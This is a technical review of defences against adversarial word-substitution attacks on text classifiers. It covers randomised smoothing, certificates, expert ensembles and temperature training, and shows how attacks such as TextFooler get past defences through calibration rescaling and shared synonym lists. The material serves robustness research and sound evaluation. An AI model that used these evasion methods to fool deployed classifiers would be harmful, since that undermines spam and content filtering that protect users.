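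A rewriter that tries to undo adversarial edits can also damage text that no attacker has altered. *ExplainableGuard*, by Guan, Zhai and colleagues (2025), uses the reasoning model DeepSeek-Reasoner to check a text's characters, words, structure and meaning, then produce a repaired version with an explanation. In one example the paper presents as a success, a mostly favourable review ended with the statement that the writer hated the film. The model changed "hate" to "love" because the word contradicted the rest of the review. An attacker had put "hate" there, but real reviewers also contradict themselves, and the same repair would reverse their stated opinion before the review reached the classifier.

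At that point, the rewriter in effect determines the sentiment, and the obvious alternative is to have the large model classify the text directly. Jiang and colleagues did not compare their system with this alternative, although it already sends every text to GPT-4o three times.

ExplainableGuard cut PromptAttack's success rate against GPT-3.5 on SST-2 from 56.0% to 40.9%, a smaller reduction than LLAMOS achieved on the same task. The attack texts were again generated before the repair was applied, and Guan and colleagues do not report accuracy on clean inputs. Both studies give undefended success rates on SST-2 that are identical to two decimal places, which suggests that neither team measured them again. Guan and colleagues say the method is too slow for real-time use with many texts, and recommend it for offline analysis or small numbers of important cases.

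## The case for averaging over many altered copies or several models

Jiang and colleagues' GPT-4o defence classifies three rewrites of a text and returns the majority label. Randomised smoothing extends this vote to hundreds or thousands of copies, which a simple program alters at random. Its supporters argue that attacks are fragile because the attacker has tuned a few words to fool one classifier on one exact text, so most random variants should break the attack. The same argument underlies the mixed-precision ensembles described earlier, which vary the model instead of the input.

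In the altered review "a refreshingly toasty and comical film", the label changed only when both "toasty" and "comical" were substituted in. If a program hides three of the six words at random, both substitutions stay visible in only one copy in five, so the other copies no longer contain the whole attack.

Averaging can also provide a guarantee against attacks, which none of the defences covered so far offers for text. With enough copies, researchers can sometimes show statistically that no attack within stated limits would change the majority label. This guarantee is called a certificate. Certified accuracy is the share of all test texts that the classifier labels correctly and with a certificate. Accuracy under any attack within the limits can't fall below it, whereas accuracy under TextFooler covers only one attack, and a better attack might reduce accuracy further.

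### Random synonyms, random masks and random samples

A smoothed classifier g returns the label that an ordinary base classifier f gives most often to random copies z of the text x:

g(x) = argmax_c P( f(z) = c )

A program estimates these probabilities by classifying a sample of copies. Three well-known methods make the copies in different ways:

- SAFER, which Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, introduced, replaces each word with a random choice from a list of up to 100 related words, including the word itself.
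- RanMASK, by Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, hides a fixed share of the words behind the placeholder that BERT learned to fill in during its original training.
- Sample Shielding classifies random samples of the text and combines the predictions.

SAFER and RanMASK also train the base classifier on randomly altered texts to help it classify the altered copies correctly. Sample Shielding leaves the classifier unchanged.

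All three need many predictions per text. Li and colleagues used 100 copies of each AG News item and 16 of each IMDB review. Certificates need more predictions. Zeng and colleagues used 5,000 copies per text.

### From a vote count to a certificate

RanMASK hides 90% of the words in each copy of a text, so each copy of a 40-word news item shows only four words. The classifier might correctly label 4,500 of 5,000 such copies "sports".

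1. The observed share is 0.90, but another sample of copies would give a slightly different figure. A standard statistical bound puts the true share at 0.893 or more, with 95% confidence.
2. Suppose an attacker changes d words. Any copy that hides all of them is identical to a copy of the original text, so its vote can't change.
3. The remaining copies show at least one changed word. Their share is Δ = 1 − C(40−d, 4) / C(40, 4), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n.
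4. In the worst case, all of these copies voted for "sports" before the attack and none do afterwards. "Sports" then keeps a share of 0.893 − Δ. If that is above one half, it still wins.

| Words changed (d) | Copies showing a changed word (Δ) | Worst-case share for "sports" | Share with β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.793 | 0.803 |
| 2 | 0.192 | 0.701 | 0.720 |
| 3 | 0.277 | 0.616 | 0.643 |
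| 4 | 0.355 | 0.538 | 0.573 |
| 5 | 0.427 | 0.466 | 0.509 |

Changing any four words therefore can't change the label. This holds whether the attacker uses synonyms, misspellings or unrelated words, so the defender doesn't need to know the attacker's synonym list. However, the proof assumes that the attacker doesn't add or delete words.

The last column shows a looser test, which Zeng and colleagues use for their published results. They multiply Δ by β, the share of correct votes before the attack among copies that show a changed position. The attack can't remove a correct vote from a copy that was already wrong, so the test is sound if β is known. But they estimate β by choosing the changed positions at random, while an attacker would choose the words that matter most. Copies that show those words are more likely to have voted correctly, so the true β may be higher than the estimate. Setting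 β to 1, as in step 4, avoids this problem.

Zeng and colleagues report that they can certify over half of AG News items against changes to five words, and over half of SST-2 sentences against changes to two. Both figures appear to be one word too high. At a masking rate of 40%, a single changed word stays visible in about 60% of copies, so even a unanimous vote could fall to 40%, and no certificate is possible. But their table lists a certificate for one changed word at that rate. The paper's algorithm increases the number of changed words, d, after each successful check, so the value it returns is the first one that failed. If the experiments used the algorithm as printed, the correct figures are four words for AG News and one for SST-2.

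A later test fits this explanation. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) ran RanMASK on AG News with 80% masking and certified a median of two words, whereas Zeng and colleagues had reported three. *MaskPure* (2024) estimates β the same way and lists a one-word certificate at only 10% masking, so it may contain the same error.

### Certifying against every synonym at once

SAFER's certificate allows any number of changed words but requires every substitute to come from a known synonym table. The certificate depends on how much the replacement lists of synonymous words overlap. To build these lists, Ye and colleagues first group words that are linked by chains of synonyms. If a group has no more than 100 words, every word in it gets the whole group as its replacement list.

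Suppose "warm", "hot" and "toasty" belong to one such group. A review containing "toasty" then produces exactly the same random copies as one containing "warm", and the substitution has no effect on the vote. In larger groups the lists overlap only partly. For each word i, let qᵢ be the smallest share of its list that it has in common with any of its synonyms. The attacker can then shift the vote share of any label by at most

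q = 1 − q₁ · q₂ · … · q_L

where L is the number of words in the text. The correct label can lose up to q and its rival can gain up to q, so the certificate requires a lead of more than 2q. With 5,000 copies and two classes, the lead must also exceed a sampling margin of about 0.046 for 99% confidence.

Longer replacement lists overlap more, which makes certification easier, but they also bring in words with different meanings. Ye and colleagues measured the effect on IMDB with a small convolutional network.

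| Maximum length of replacement list | 20 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (%) | 88.5 | 88.5 | 88.1 | 84.8 | 67.5 |
| Certified accuracy (%) | 65.6 | 77.3 | 81.2 | 80.0 | 65.1 |

Increasing the length to 100 raises certified accuracy by almost 16 points and lowers clean accuracy by 0.4 points. Beyond that, both fall. With BERT, certified accuracy on IMDB reached 87.4%, while an undefended BERT attacked with TextFooler had an accuracy of 20.1%. Results were much weaker on Amazon reviews, which have five possible labels, and the small network's certified accuracy there was 24.9%.

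Li and colleagues measured SAFER's accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler at 39.5%, well below the 87.4%, but their attacker used a different synonym list from the defender's, which the certificate doesn't cover. They also averaged raw scores instead of counting votes. On AG News, giving SAFER the attacker's list raised its accuracy under TextFooler from 31.8% to 46.6%. In practice, a defender rarely knows the attacker's list, so SAFER's certified accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy against an attacker who chooses words freely.

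### What certificates cost on clean text

RanMASK's masking rate controls both the certificate and the clean accuracy. If RanMASK masks a share ρ of the words in each copy of a long text, all d words that an attacker changed are masked in about ρ^d of the copies. Even with a unanimous vote, ρ^d has to exceed one half. Certifying against one changed word therefore requires masking more than 50% of the text, and certifying against five requires about 87%.

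Such rates reduce clean accuracy much less on news items than on film reviews. Zeng and colleagues measured it on both for RoBERTa with RanMASK (in per cent).

| Share of words masked | AG News | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2 | 91.2 |
| 60% | 95.7 | 84.3 |
| 80% | 92.0 | 81.4 |
| 90% | 91.1 | 49.6 |

In Li and colleagues' comparison, RanMASK with 90% masking lowered BERT's clean accuracy on AG News from 94.5% to 91.7%. With averaged scores, it raised accuracy under TextFooler from 19.1% to 37.9%, so it breaks even when 13% of inputs are attacked. Its 49.5% accuracy under BERT-Attack was the highest of any defence they tested on AG News. BERT-Attack generates its own substitutes, so a defence that makes no assumptions about synonyms should have an advantage against it.

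Lower masking rates reduce clean accuracy less but also protect less against attacks. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) retrained RanMASK with 30% masking on AG News. Clean accuracy was 93.5%, and accuracy under three attacks ranged from 22.5% to 42.9%. RanMASK cannot certify robustness at that masking rate.

Huang and colleagues' own method, CERT-ED, deletes random words instead of masking them. Its certificate covers insertions and deletions as well as substitutions, which matters for spam because spammers can easily add words. They trained RoBERTa on five datasets, including LUN and SatNews, which are used for detecting unreliable news. Each prediction used 1,000 altered copies of the text.

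| Dataset | Average words | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, CERT-ED | Median number of edits certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 94.8 | 93.3 | 2 |
| IMDB | 231 | 93.5 | 88.3 | 2 |
| Spam-assassin | 228 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 6 |
| LUN | 270 | 99.2 | 98.3 | 6 |
| SatNews | 385 | 94.2 | 92.1 | 8 |

The spam result is the best argument for certification. CERT-ED deleted 90% of each message and lost only 0.2 points of clean accuracy. It certified at least half of the messages against six edits, the most its formula allows at that deletion rate, so the vote on those messages must have been nearly unanimous.

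But a spammer can add a whole paragraph, which takes far more than six edits, and CERT-ED guarantees nothing about changes larger than those it certifies. On AG News and IMDB, its median certificate covers two edits, while Li and colleagues' limits allow about 13 and 20, respectively.

### Why topic texts survive deletion

Many words in a news item usually indicate its topic. If ten words in a 44-word item indicate sport and each copy keeps four words at random, about two copies in three contain at least one of the ten. If the label instead depends on a single word, only 9% of copies keep that word. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a sentence whose only positive word is "love". Once the masking rate passes 50%, most copies lack that word and the vote becomes unreliable.

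RanMASK works better on longer texts in topic classification because they contain more topic words. On AG News items of 11 to 20 words, it lowered RoBERTa's clean accuracy from 93.1% to 80.0%. On items of more than 50 words, clean accuracy fell only from 95.1% to 90.2%. With RanMASK, accuracy under TextFooler was 30.4% on the short items and 66.3% on the long ones. On SST-2, with 30% masking, accuracy under TextFooler stayed between 12% and 16% at every length, probably because longer sentences have few extra sentiment words.

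Heavy masking can also lower clean accuracy on long reviews. RanMASK raised clean accuracy on IMDB from 91.5% to 93.0% with 30% masking in Zeng and colleagues' tests, but lowered it from 93.5% to 86.9% with 90% masking in Huang and colleagues' tests. A developer of a sentiment classifier may therefore have to choose between keeping clean accuracy and having any certificate.

Inference tasks are harder still, because the label depends on how two sentences relate. "The shop is not open on Sundays" contradicts "The shop is open on Sundays", but deleting "not" makes them agree. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* compared the clean accuracy of BERT under several randomised defences (in per cent).

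| Defence | SST-2 | MR | MNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4 | 84.2 | 83.5 | 94.9 |
| SAFER | 89.3 | 85.5 | 78.0 | 91.2 |
| Sample Shielding | 76.8 | 76.2 | 41.4 | 90.8 |
| SHIELD | 88.8 | 82.1 | 79.5 | 92.4 |

Sample Shielding halved accuracy on MNLI, where guessing among the three labels would give about 33%. Part of the loss probably comes from using a classifier that wasn't trained on fragments. RanMASK trains its classifier on masked text. On SNLI, a similar inference dataset, it hid only 15% of the words, and clean accuracy fell from 91.0% to between 86% and 90%.

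In the same comparison, Sample Shielding had one of the better scores on MNLI under TextFooler, an "adversarial accuracy" of 17.5%. That measure ignores the texts that the defence caused BERT to misclassify. Counting those texts, accuracy under attack was about 7%, compared with 1% for undefended BERT, and the defence reduces total errors only if attackers alter more than 87% of inputs. On AG News, accuracy under attack rose from 17% to 48%, and the defence reduces total errors if attackers alter more than 12% of inputs.

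### How a vote hides the attacker's signal

SAFER and RanMASK both reported much higher accuracy under attack than the figures above. Li and colleagues traced the difference to how the program combines the copies' predictions. It can count one vote per copy, or average the copies' raw scores and choose the label with the highest average. They ran TextFooler on AG News against both versions, with results in per cent.

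| Defence | Clean accuracy | Under attack, votes | Under attack, averaged scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 94.3 | 78.6 | 31.8 |
| RanMASK, 5% masked | 94.5 | 68.6 | 21.5 |
| RanMASK, 90% masked | 91.7 | 47.9 | 37.9 |

Undefended BERT scored 19.1%. SAFER appears to stop most attacks when it counts votes, but when it averages scores, it protects only about one in six of the texts that BERT would otherwise misclassify.

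Li and colleagues attribute the gap to nearly unanimous votes, which hide the small changes in confidence that guide TextFooler. If a substitution slightly lowers the classifier's confidence on all 100 copies but changes none of their labels, the average score falls while the vote remains 100 to 0.

RanMASK with 5% masking is a useful check on this explanation. It hides only about two words of an average news item and can't certify any text, yet when it uses votes it far outscores the version that hides 90%. Zeng and colleagues also measured how evenly the votes were split, using entropy, which is 0 for a unanimous vote. When TextFooler began its search, the average entropy was 0.006 for SAFER, 0.025 for RanMASK with 5% masking and 0.587 with 90%. The choice between votes and averages changed the result more when the vote was closer to unanimous.

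Hiding the signal still has some value because many real attackers will use standard programs, and both teams expect voting to help in deployed systems. But hiding the signal doesn't hinder attacks that need only labels, or an attacker who can calculate the average scores from a copy of the base classifier.

The certificates apply to the voting version, and better attacks can't invalidate them. For attacks within the certificate's limits, the worst-case accuracy of a voting classifier is between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under the best known attack. For SAFER on AG News, 78.6% is therefore an upper limit on robustness to this attacker, and a stronger search could lower it.

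### Random weights on several experts

SHIELD randomises the model instead of the text. It keeps BERT's main layers and replaces the last layer with several small classifiers, called experts. It combines their outputs with random weights, so the model changes as an attacker submits trial texts. The main layers process each text only once, which makes SHIELD much faster than classifying a hundred copies.

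*Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* found that SHIELD raised accuracy under TextFooler only from about 4% to 6% on SST-2 and from 17% to 19% on AG News, while lowering clean accuracy by 3.6 and 2.5 points. On SST-2, SHIELD would improve overall accuracy only if more than about 70% of inputs were attacked. It also failed to stop Liu and colleagues' transfer attack, described earlier.

This may be because all the experts read the same vectors from BERT's main layers. If a substitution has moved those vectors into the region of the wrong class, most weightings of the experts will probably give the wrong answer. Random masking changes the text before BERT reads it, so the copies differ from the start.

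### Certificates without averaging

*RobustMask* (2025) applies random masking to models that rank search results. Other research seeks guarantees that need only one prediction per text. An early method, interval bound propagation, calculates the range of values that each layer could produce for any permitted substitution. The ranges widen from layer to layer, so the guarantees become loose, and researchers have struggled to apply the method to models as large as BERT.

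Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, limit how strongly a model's output can respond to changes in its word vectors. Their method extends Growth Bound Matrices (GBM), which two of them proposed in 2025. If δ is the change in the word vectors, each output Fᵢ satisfies

|Fᵢ(x + δ) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ |δⱼ| |δₖ|

M bounds the slope of the output with respect to each input number, and T bounds how quickly that slope changes. Training adds the entries of both to the loss, so the model learns to respond less sharply to changes in its input. If the largest possible change in the output is too small to close the gap between the top two scores, no permitted substitution can change the label.

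M already limits the slope at every permitted input, so the first sum is a valid bound by itself, and adding the term with T only loosens it. Any benefit from T must come from its effect on training.

Bouri and colleagues report 90.7% "certified robust accuracy" for a convolutional network on Yahoo! Answers, a set of questions in ten topics. They ran the PSO attack on 1,000 texts that the model had classified correctly and counted how many stayed correct. The figure therefore measures resistance to one attack rather than certified accuracy in the usual sense. They don't report how many texts the bound itself certifies.

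S-GBT lowered clean accuracy on this task from 72.6% to 63.3%. Its accuracy under PSO was about 57%, counting the texts it misclassified before the attack as errors. GBM has 72.8% clean accuracy and a published score of 67.3% under PSO, but it is unclear which texts that score covers. If it also covers only texts classified correctly before the attack, GBM's accuracy under attack is 49%, which is lower than S-GBT's. If it covers all texts, GBM is more accurate than S-GBT both with and without an attack.

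S-GBT lowered clean accuracy much less for a recurrent network on IMDB, from 89.1% to 88.4%. Under PWWS, the network still classified about 76% of all reviews correctly. The attacker could use only eight near neighbours of each word, so these results are not comparable with Li and colleagues' tests. Bouri and colleagues derived their formulas for convolutional and recurrent networks, and they have not yet extended the method to BERT or to attacks that insert or delete words.

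## The case that many reported gains are overstated

Except for certified defences, the gains reported for text defences rest on an attack program's failure to find a rewording that changes the label. The defence may have removed such rewordings, or it may only have made them harder to find. Accuracy under attack rises in both cases, but if the rewordings still exist, the protection lasts only until a different search finds them.

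Sceptics accept that some defences work, but argue that the usual tests can't distinguish real gains from apparent ones, and that the test settings often decide the result. The most striking evidence comes from Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), who tripled a classifier's accuracy under attack without changing any of its predictions (*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*).

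### Tripling the score by changing only the confidence

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that predictions with a probability of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. Raina and colleagues deliberately miscalibrated a trained DeBERTa model and then let an attacker restore its calibration. They used the Rotten Tomatoes dataset of film-review sentences, also called MR.

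1. Train the classifier in the ordinary way.
2. Divide its raw scores by a temperature T far below 1 before the softmax, which makes nearly every probability close to 0 or 1.
3. Run the standard attacks against this overconfident version.
4. Now let the attacker choose a second temperature, the one that gives the correct labels of some ordinary texts the highest total log-probability, and divide the scores by that as well.
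5. Run the attacks against the rescaled copy, then submit the finished texts to the overconfident version.

Dividing all the scores by the same positive number does not change which is largest. Clean accuracy therefore stayed at 89.0% throughout, and any text that fools the rescaled copy also fools the version in use. The table shows accuracy under attack in per cent.

| Attack | Ordinary model | Overconfident model | Overconfident model, attacker rescales |
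|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 17.8 | 54.4 | 17.8 |
| PWWS | 20.4 | 59.3 | 20.5 |
| DeepWordBug | 20.1 | 65.6 | 21.6 |
| BAE | 31.4 | 37.7 | 31.4 |

On AG News, the same trick raised an undefended classifier's accuracy under TextFooler from 31.6% to 84.8%. FreeLB++, the best single model in Li and colleagues' comparison, reached 51.5% on that dataset. The two studies used different models and attack settings, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but at face value the undefended classifier would appear more robust than FreeLB++.

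### Why extreme confidence hides the search direction

The film review used earlier shows what happens to TextFooler's search when the probability of the correct class stops changing. The middle column repeats the illustrative probabilities, and the last column shows the probabilities that the same raw scores produce with T = 0.05.

| Text submitted | Probability of "positive", T = 1 | Probability of "positive", T = 0.05 |
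|---|---|---|
| a refreshingly warm and funny film | 0.96 | 1.0000000 |
| … with "warm" deleted | 0.84 | 1.0000000 |
| … with "funny" deleted | 0.71 | 1.0000000 |
| a refreshingly warm and comical film | 0.68 | 0.9999997 |
| a refreshingly toasty and comical film | 0.41 | 0.0007 |

A 32-bit decimal can't hold any value between about 0.99999994 and 1, so the program records exactly 1 for the first three texts. Both deletions therefore get an importance score of zero, and the program tries the words in an arbitrary order. If it starts with "warm", replacing that word alone will probably leave the score at 1, so the program will keep the original word and move on. The altered review in the last row still fools the classifier, with even more confidence than before, but the attacker no longer has changes in the score to guide the search towards it.

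Raina and colleagues compared how TextFooler and PWWS ranked the words in each sentence for the ordinary and the overconfident model, across the whole dataset. The average rank correlation was 0.29 for TextFooler and 0.28 for PWWS, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The attacks therefore still had some information about which words mattered, though it was very noisy, which explains why they succeeded on some texts.

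Very low confidence can have the same effect. A very high temperature lowered average confidence on Rotten Tomatoes to 50.00007% and raised accuracy under DeepWordBug from 20.1% to 32.2%. The simple rescaling in step 4 failed, probably because the right temperature lies in the narrow range between 0 and 1, where the optimiser has trouble finding it. Raina and colleagues instead searched directly for the temperature at which DeepWordBug was most effective on a separate set of texts. With that temperature, accuracy fell to 22.0% under DeepWordBug and to 17.8% under TextFooler, which matches the ordinary model's accuracy under TextFooler.

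### How training produces overconfidence by accident

Some training methods unintentionally distort a model's confidence scores. Raina and colleagues noticed this while adapting Danskin's Descent Direction, an adversarial training method from image recognition that combines several worst-case versions of each training example. The resulting model was 99.97% confident on average, and its accuracy under TextFooler fell from 56.5% to 18.4% after calibration.

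The team traced the overconfidence to a single step, gradient normalisation, which scales the gradient to the same length before every update. In ordinary training, texts that the model already labels confidently change the weights less and less. With normalisation, a batch of easy texts moves the weights as far as a batch of hard ones, which probably keeps pushing the raw scores apart. When the team shortened only unusually long gradients, average confidence stayed at about 97%, the same as with no adjustment.

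Adding gradient normalisation to other methods produced the same apparent gains. The table shows accuracy under TextFooler on Rotten Tomatoes, in per cent.

| Training method | With normalisation, before calibration | With normalisation, after calibration | Without normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.2 | 18.8 | 17.8 |
| PGD | 58.0 | 17.7 | 19.9 |
| ASCC | 54.3 | 15.1 | 15.1 |

These results also show that the small gains from the standard methods, PGD and FreeLB, are not an artefact of overconfidence. Each method gained about two points on this dataset, and without normalised weight updates, calibration changed their scores by less than 0.1 points under TextFooler. Both methods divide by the length of a gradient when they shift the word vectors, but that step is separate from the weight update and does not make the model overconfident. Nobody seems to have run the same check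 on FreeLB++, for which Li and colleagues measured much larger gains on AG News three years earlier.

Testing without calibration can even rank defences in the wrong order. Raina and colleagues varied the number of search steps in the Danskin method. With three steps, accuracy under the PWWS attack was 61.1% before calibration and 23.1% after it. With seven steps, it was 40.1% before and 31.2% after. A developer who trusted the uncalibrated figures would have picked the weaker three-step model and missed the seven-step model's real gain of almost 11 points over ordinary training.

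Attack texts transferred from another model are a poor substitute for calibration. The Danskin model's accuracy was 52.5% on texts that TextFooler had made against the ordinary model, but only 18.4% under the calibrated attack. A test that only reuses existing attack texts, as in Neshaei and colleagues' study of quantization, can therefore miss most of a model's weak points.

### Two reports on temperature training

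Raina and colleagues also asked whether raising the temperature during training gives real protection. A higher temperature forces the model to widen the gap between its raw scores, so an attacker may have to do more to close it. DeBERTa trained at T = 200 had an accuracy under TextFooler on Rotten Tomatoes of 56.6% before calibration and 26.8% after it, compared with 18.8% for a calibrated model trained at the usual temperature. Calibration removed around three-quarters of the apparent gain, leaving eight points.

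Wang and Lin reported that TTSO, which uses the same idea, raised DeBERTa's result on the same dataset from 9.9% to 47.8%. They cite the warning about illusory robustness and credit TTSO with overcoming the problem. But they do not mention rescaling the scores before the attack, in either the main text or the appendices. They describe running the attack programs with default settings.

Wang and Lin also used a later version of DeBERTa and a training temperature (T) of 10 instead of 200. Neither difference explains much, because Raina and colleagues also tried T = 10 and both teams also tested BERT and RoBERTa. The table compares percentage accuracy under TextFooler in Raina and colleagues' results, which include calibration, with Wang and Lin's results from the default attack.

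| Model | Usual temperature, calibrated | T = 10, calibrated | Usual temperature, default attack | T = 10, default attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 21.0 | 25.9 | 3.9 | 35.3 |
| RoBERTa | 17.0 | 22.0 | 6.8 | 42.4 |
| DeBERTa | 18.8 | 23.2 | 9.9 | 47.8 |

The gain is 4 to 5 points in every calibrated comparison and 31 to 38 points in every comparison with the default attack. Missing calibration is the obvious explanation for the difference.

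The query counts also suggest this. Against DeBERTa on this dataset, TextBugger used 48 queries per text with no defence, 52 with label smoothing and 118 with TTSO, although TTSO's accuracy under that attack was only 11 points above label smoothing's. An attack that makes progress soon reaches its limit on how far the text may differ from the original and stops, whereas one whose edits don't change the scores leaves each word alone and tries the next, which takes many more queries. This evidence is circumstantial, but rerunning TTSO with rescaled scores would settle the matter with little work.

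For now, 5 to 8 points is a safer estimate of what temperature training adds on short film reviews. On Wang and Lin's figures for DeBERTa, TTSO reduces total errors once attackers alter about 1% of inputs, but on the calibrated figures that threshold rises to about 8% with T = 10 and 11% with T = 200.

The benefit also depends on the dataset. On the Emotion tweets, a training temperature of 20 changed Raina and colleagues' calibrated accuracy under TextFooler by 0.1 points. On AG News it lowered accuracy from 29.5% to 23.5% with the full training set but raised it from 32.3% to 38.3% when they trained on about a tenth of the data, and they don't know why.

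### Defences that know the attacker's synonyms

A test can also favour the defender by giving it the attacker's synonym list, as happened in several papers on defences built on such lists. In the comparison described earlier, DNE's accuracy under TextFooler on AG News was 44.9% with the attacker's list and 28.7% with a different one. Undefended BERT scored 19.1%, so DNE lost 63% of its gain over BERT when the list changed. SAFER and ASCC each lost 54% of theirs.

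The gains shrank this much even though the attacker's and defender's synonym lists overlapped a lot. Li and colleagues took the attacker's synonyms from word vectors adjusted to bring synonyms together and push opposites apart, and the defender's from ordinary word vectors. About 70% of the words in the defender's list also appeared in the attacker's, and for those words the attacker's list contained 73% of the defender's synonyms. Even the smaller gains may be overstated, because the attacker did not deliberately pick synonyms that the defender had left out. A much longer defender's list would miss fewer synonyms, but Ye and colleagues' results for SAFER suggest that it would also lower clean accuracy.

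Li and colleagues recommend that researchers assume the defender can't see the attacker's list of synonyms. That seems right for a public service, because people who post reviews or send spam aren't limited to synonyms from a particular set of word vectors.

### One defence, four scores

Together, these choices can support almost any conclusion about a defence. All four figures below are for BERT protected by SAFER and attacked by TextFooler on AG News.

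| Test conditions | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|
| Limited attacker, votes counted, different synonym list | 78.6 |
| Limited attacker, scores averaged, attacker's synonym list | 46.6 |
| Limited attacker, scores averaged, different synonym list | 31.8 |
| No limit on queries | about 14 |

The first three figures come from Li and colleagues. The last comes from *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* and has been converted from that paper's own definition of adversarial accuracy. Undefended BERT's accuracy under attack was 19.1% in one study and about 17% in the other, so SAFER either quadruples it or slightly reduces it, depending on the figure used. The missing query limit is probably not the whole reason for the lowest figure, because the two teams' versions of SAFER may also differ.

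Both teams' rules are defensible. Li and colleagues wanted alterations that readers wouldn't notice, and they argue that unlimited queries are unfair to defenders because almost no model stays accurate against them. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* sets no limit because it aimed to test every defence under the hardest conditions, and it notes that the field has no established protocol. But because the rules differ, comparing a score from one paper with a score from another is misleading.

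Published results differ widely even for the same undefended model. For plain BERT on the MR sentences, accuracy under the TextFooler attack is 3.9% in Wang and Lin's tests, about 9% in *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, 11.5% in Jin and colleagues' original study and 21.0% in Raina and colleagues'. The teams with the highest and lowest figures both report using the default settings of the TextAttack library. Neither team explains the gap, which is twice as large as the calibrated gain from temperature training.

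Gains in attack research can be overstated too. Jin and colleagues reported that TextFooler succeeded more often than an older attack based on a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects and recombines altered texts. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that TextFooler accepted substitutes with a word similarity of 0.5, while the genetic attack required 0.75. When both followed the same rules, the genetic search was more successful. Jin and colleagues' paper gives TextFooler's minimum as 0.7, so this standard attack seems to exist in more than one version.

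### Real attackers are limited too

Some of this criticism applies only if the attacker can see the scores in order to rescale them, and many services don't show them. Full-precision probabilities would be enough, because their logarithms equal the raw scores up to a constant that doesn't affect the softmax. But if a service rounded its probabilities to four decimal places, the ordinary review and both versions with a word deleted in the example above would all be reported as 1.0000. Rescaling couldn't recover the difference, so overconfidence would slow the attacker down.

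It is odd, though, to credit a training method with hiding confidence scores from attackers, since a service that returns only the label hides just as much. This needs no extra training and works with any classifier. The service's staff can also still use the scores to send doubtful cases to a human reviewer. They can't do this with an overconfident model, which gives its mistakes equally high scores. Hiding the scores also doesn't stop label-only or transfer attacks.

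Query limits are a better argument, but they don't protect equally against every method. Raina and colleagues note that simple calibration requires only predictions on ordinary texts, which don't look suspicious. Searching for the most damaging temperature means sending many similar altered texts, which a service is more likely to detect and block. A test can reasonably include a query limit if the service under study enforces one, but it should use the service's actual limit and an attack designed to work within it.

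### Altered texts that no longer mean the same

The other reply is that the attacks themselves may be flawed, because they can change what a text means. If an altered review no longer praises the film, a classifier that calls it negative has made no mistake. Morris and colleagues asked people whether the changes made by two attacks, TextFooler and the genetic attack, preserved the original meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for the genetic attack, both below the 4 ("agree") that the researchers had proposed as the minimum for a valid example. A grammar checker also found more errors in the altered version than in the original for half of TextFooler's texts.

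One of their examples began as praise for a director and screenwriter who "deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler changed this to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT's prediction changed from positive to negative. Many readers would also judge the new sentence negative. The usual scoring counts BERT's new prediction as an error, but counts a defended model as correct if it still predicts "positive".

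Morris and colleagues kept TextFooler's search method but required closer synonyms, more similar sentences and no new grammatical errors, with thresholds based on people's ratings. The attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. If that held generally, a classifier with 86% clean accuracy would keep at least 69% under attack, and a defence could add no more than 17 points unless it also improved clean accuracy. Gains of 30 or 40 points would have to come partly from altered texts that should not have counted as successful attacks.

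Even so, some of the undefended classifier's errors are real. Jin and colleagues' judges gave the original and altered versions the same label in 92% of cases. That looks much better than an average rating of 3.28, but the studies measured different things, and a sentence can lose some of its meaning and keep its label. Replacing "ride" with "motorbike" in a film review is absurd, but it doesn't turn praise into criticism, and the label is what matters when scoring a classifier. However, Jin and colleagues' sample was small and came from attacks on an older network, which probably took fewer changes to fool, so the share of invalid texts in BERT experiments is uncertain.

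A careful attacker might also exceed the success rate of under 20%, which comes from TextFooler's greedy search. A better search might find more valid texts under the same strict rules. The right rules depend on the setting. Morris and colleagues give the example of people sharing an illegal PDF, where readers know that someone has altered the file and don't mind as long as they can follow it. A spammer may accept clumsy grammar for the same reason.

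*Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) proposes a "real" attack success rate, which counts an altered text only if it changes the classifier's label and human annotators agree that it keeps the meaning of the original. If an attack changes 90% of correct answers but annotators accept only half of the altered texts, its real success rate is 45%. Having people read the texts is expensive, but a sample of a few hundred would be enough to show whether a large gain remains under this measure.

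### What a credible evaluation needs

No single study yet seems to have run all of the following tests, though most have a precedent in the literature.

- **Attack the whole system afresh.** Every trial text should pass through the complete defence, including any filter, rewriter or vote.
- **Rescale the scores.** Try a range of temperatures during the attack and report the lowest accuracy. Raina and colleagues found that a more flexible form of rescaling sometimes made the attack much weaker, so one failed attempt proves little.
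- **Report average confidence.** The ordinary DeBERTa model was 97% confident on clean texts and 86% on altered ones. Confidence above 99.9% on both is a warning sign.
- **Add attacks that ignore the scores.** If a label-only or transfer attack succeeds more often than one that sees the probabilities, the defence is probably hiding the signal.
- **Keep the attacker's synonyms secret**, and average the raw scores of any ensemble.
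- **State every limit on the attacker, then loosen each in turn.** A gain that disappears when the attacker may change a few more words is worth knowing about before deployment.
- **Rerun the undefended model with the same code**, on the same texts and with several random starts. In Raina and colleagues' tests of temperature training, accuracy with T = 200 had a standard deviation of 4.6 points across runs, more than half the size of the gain.
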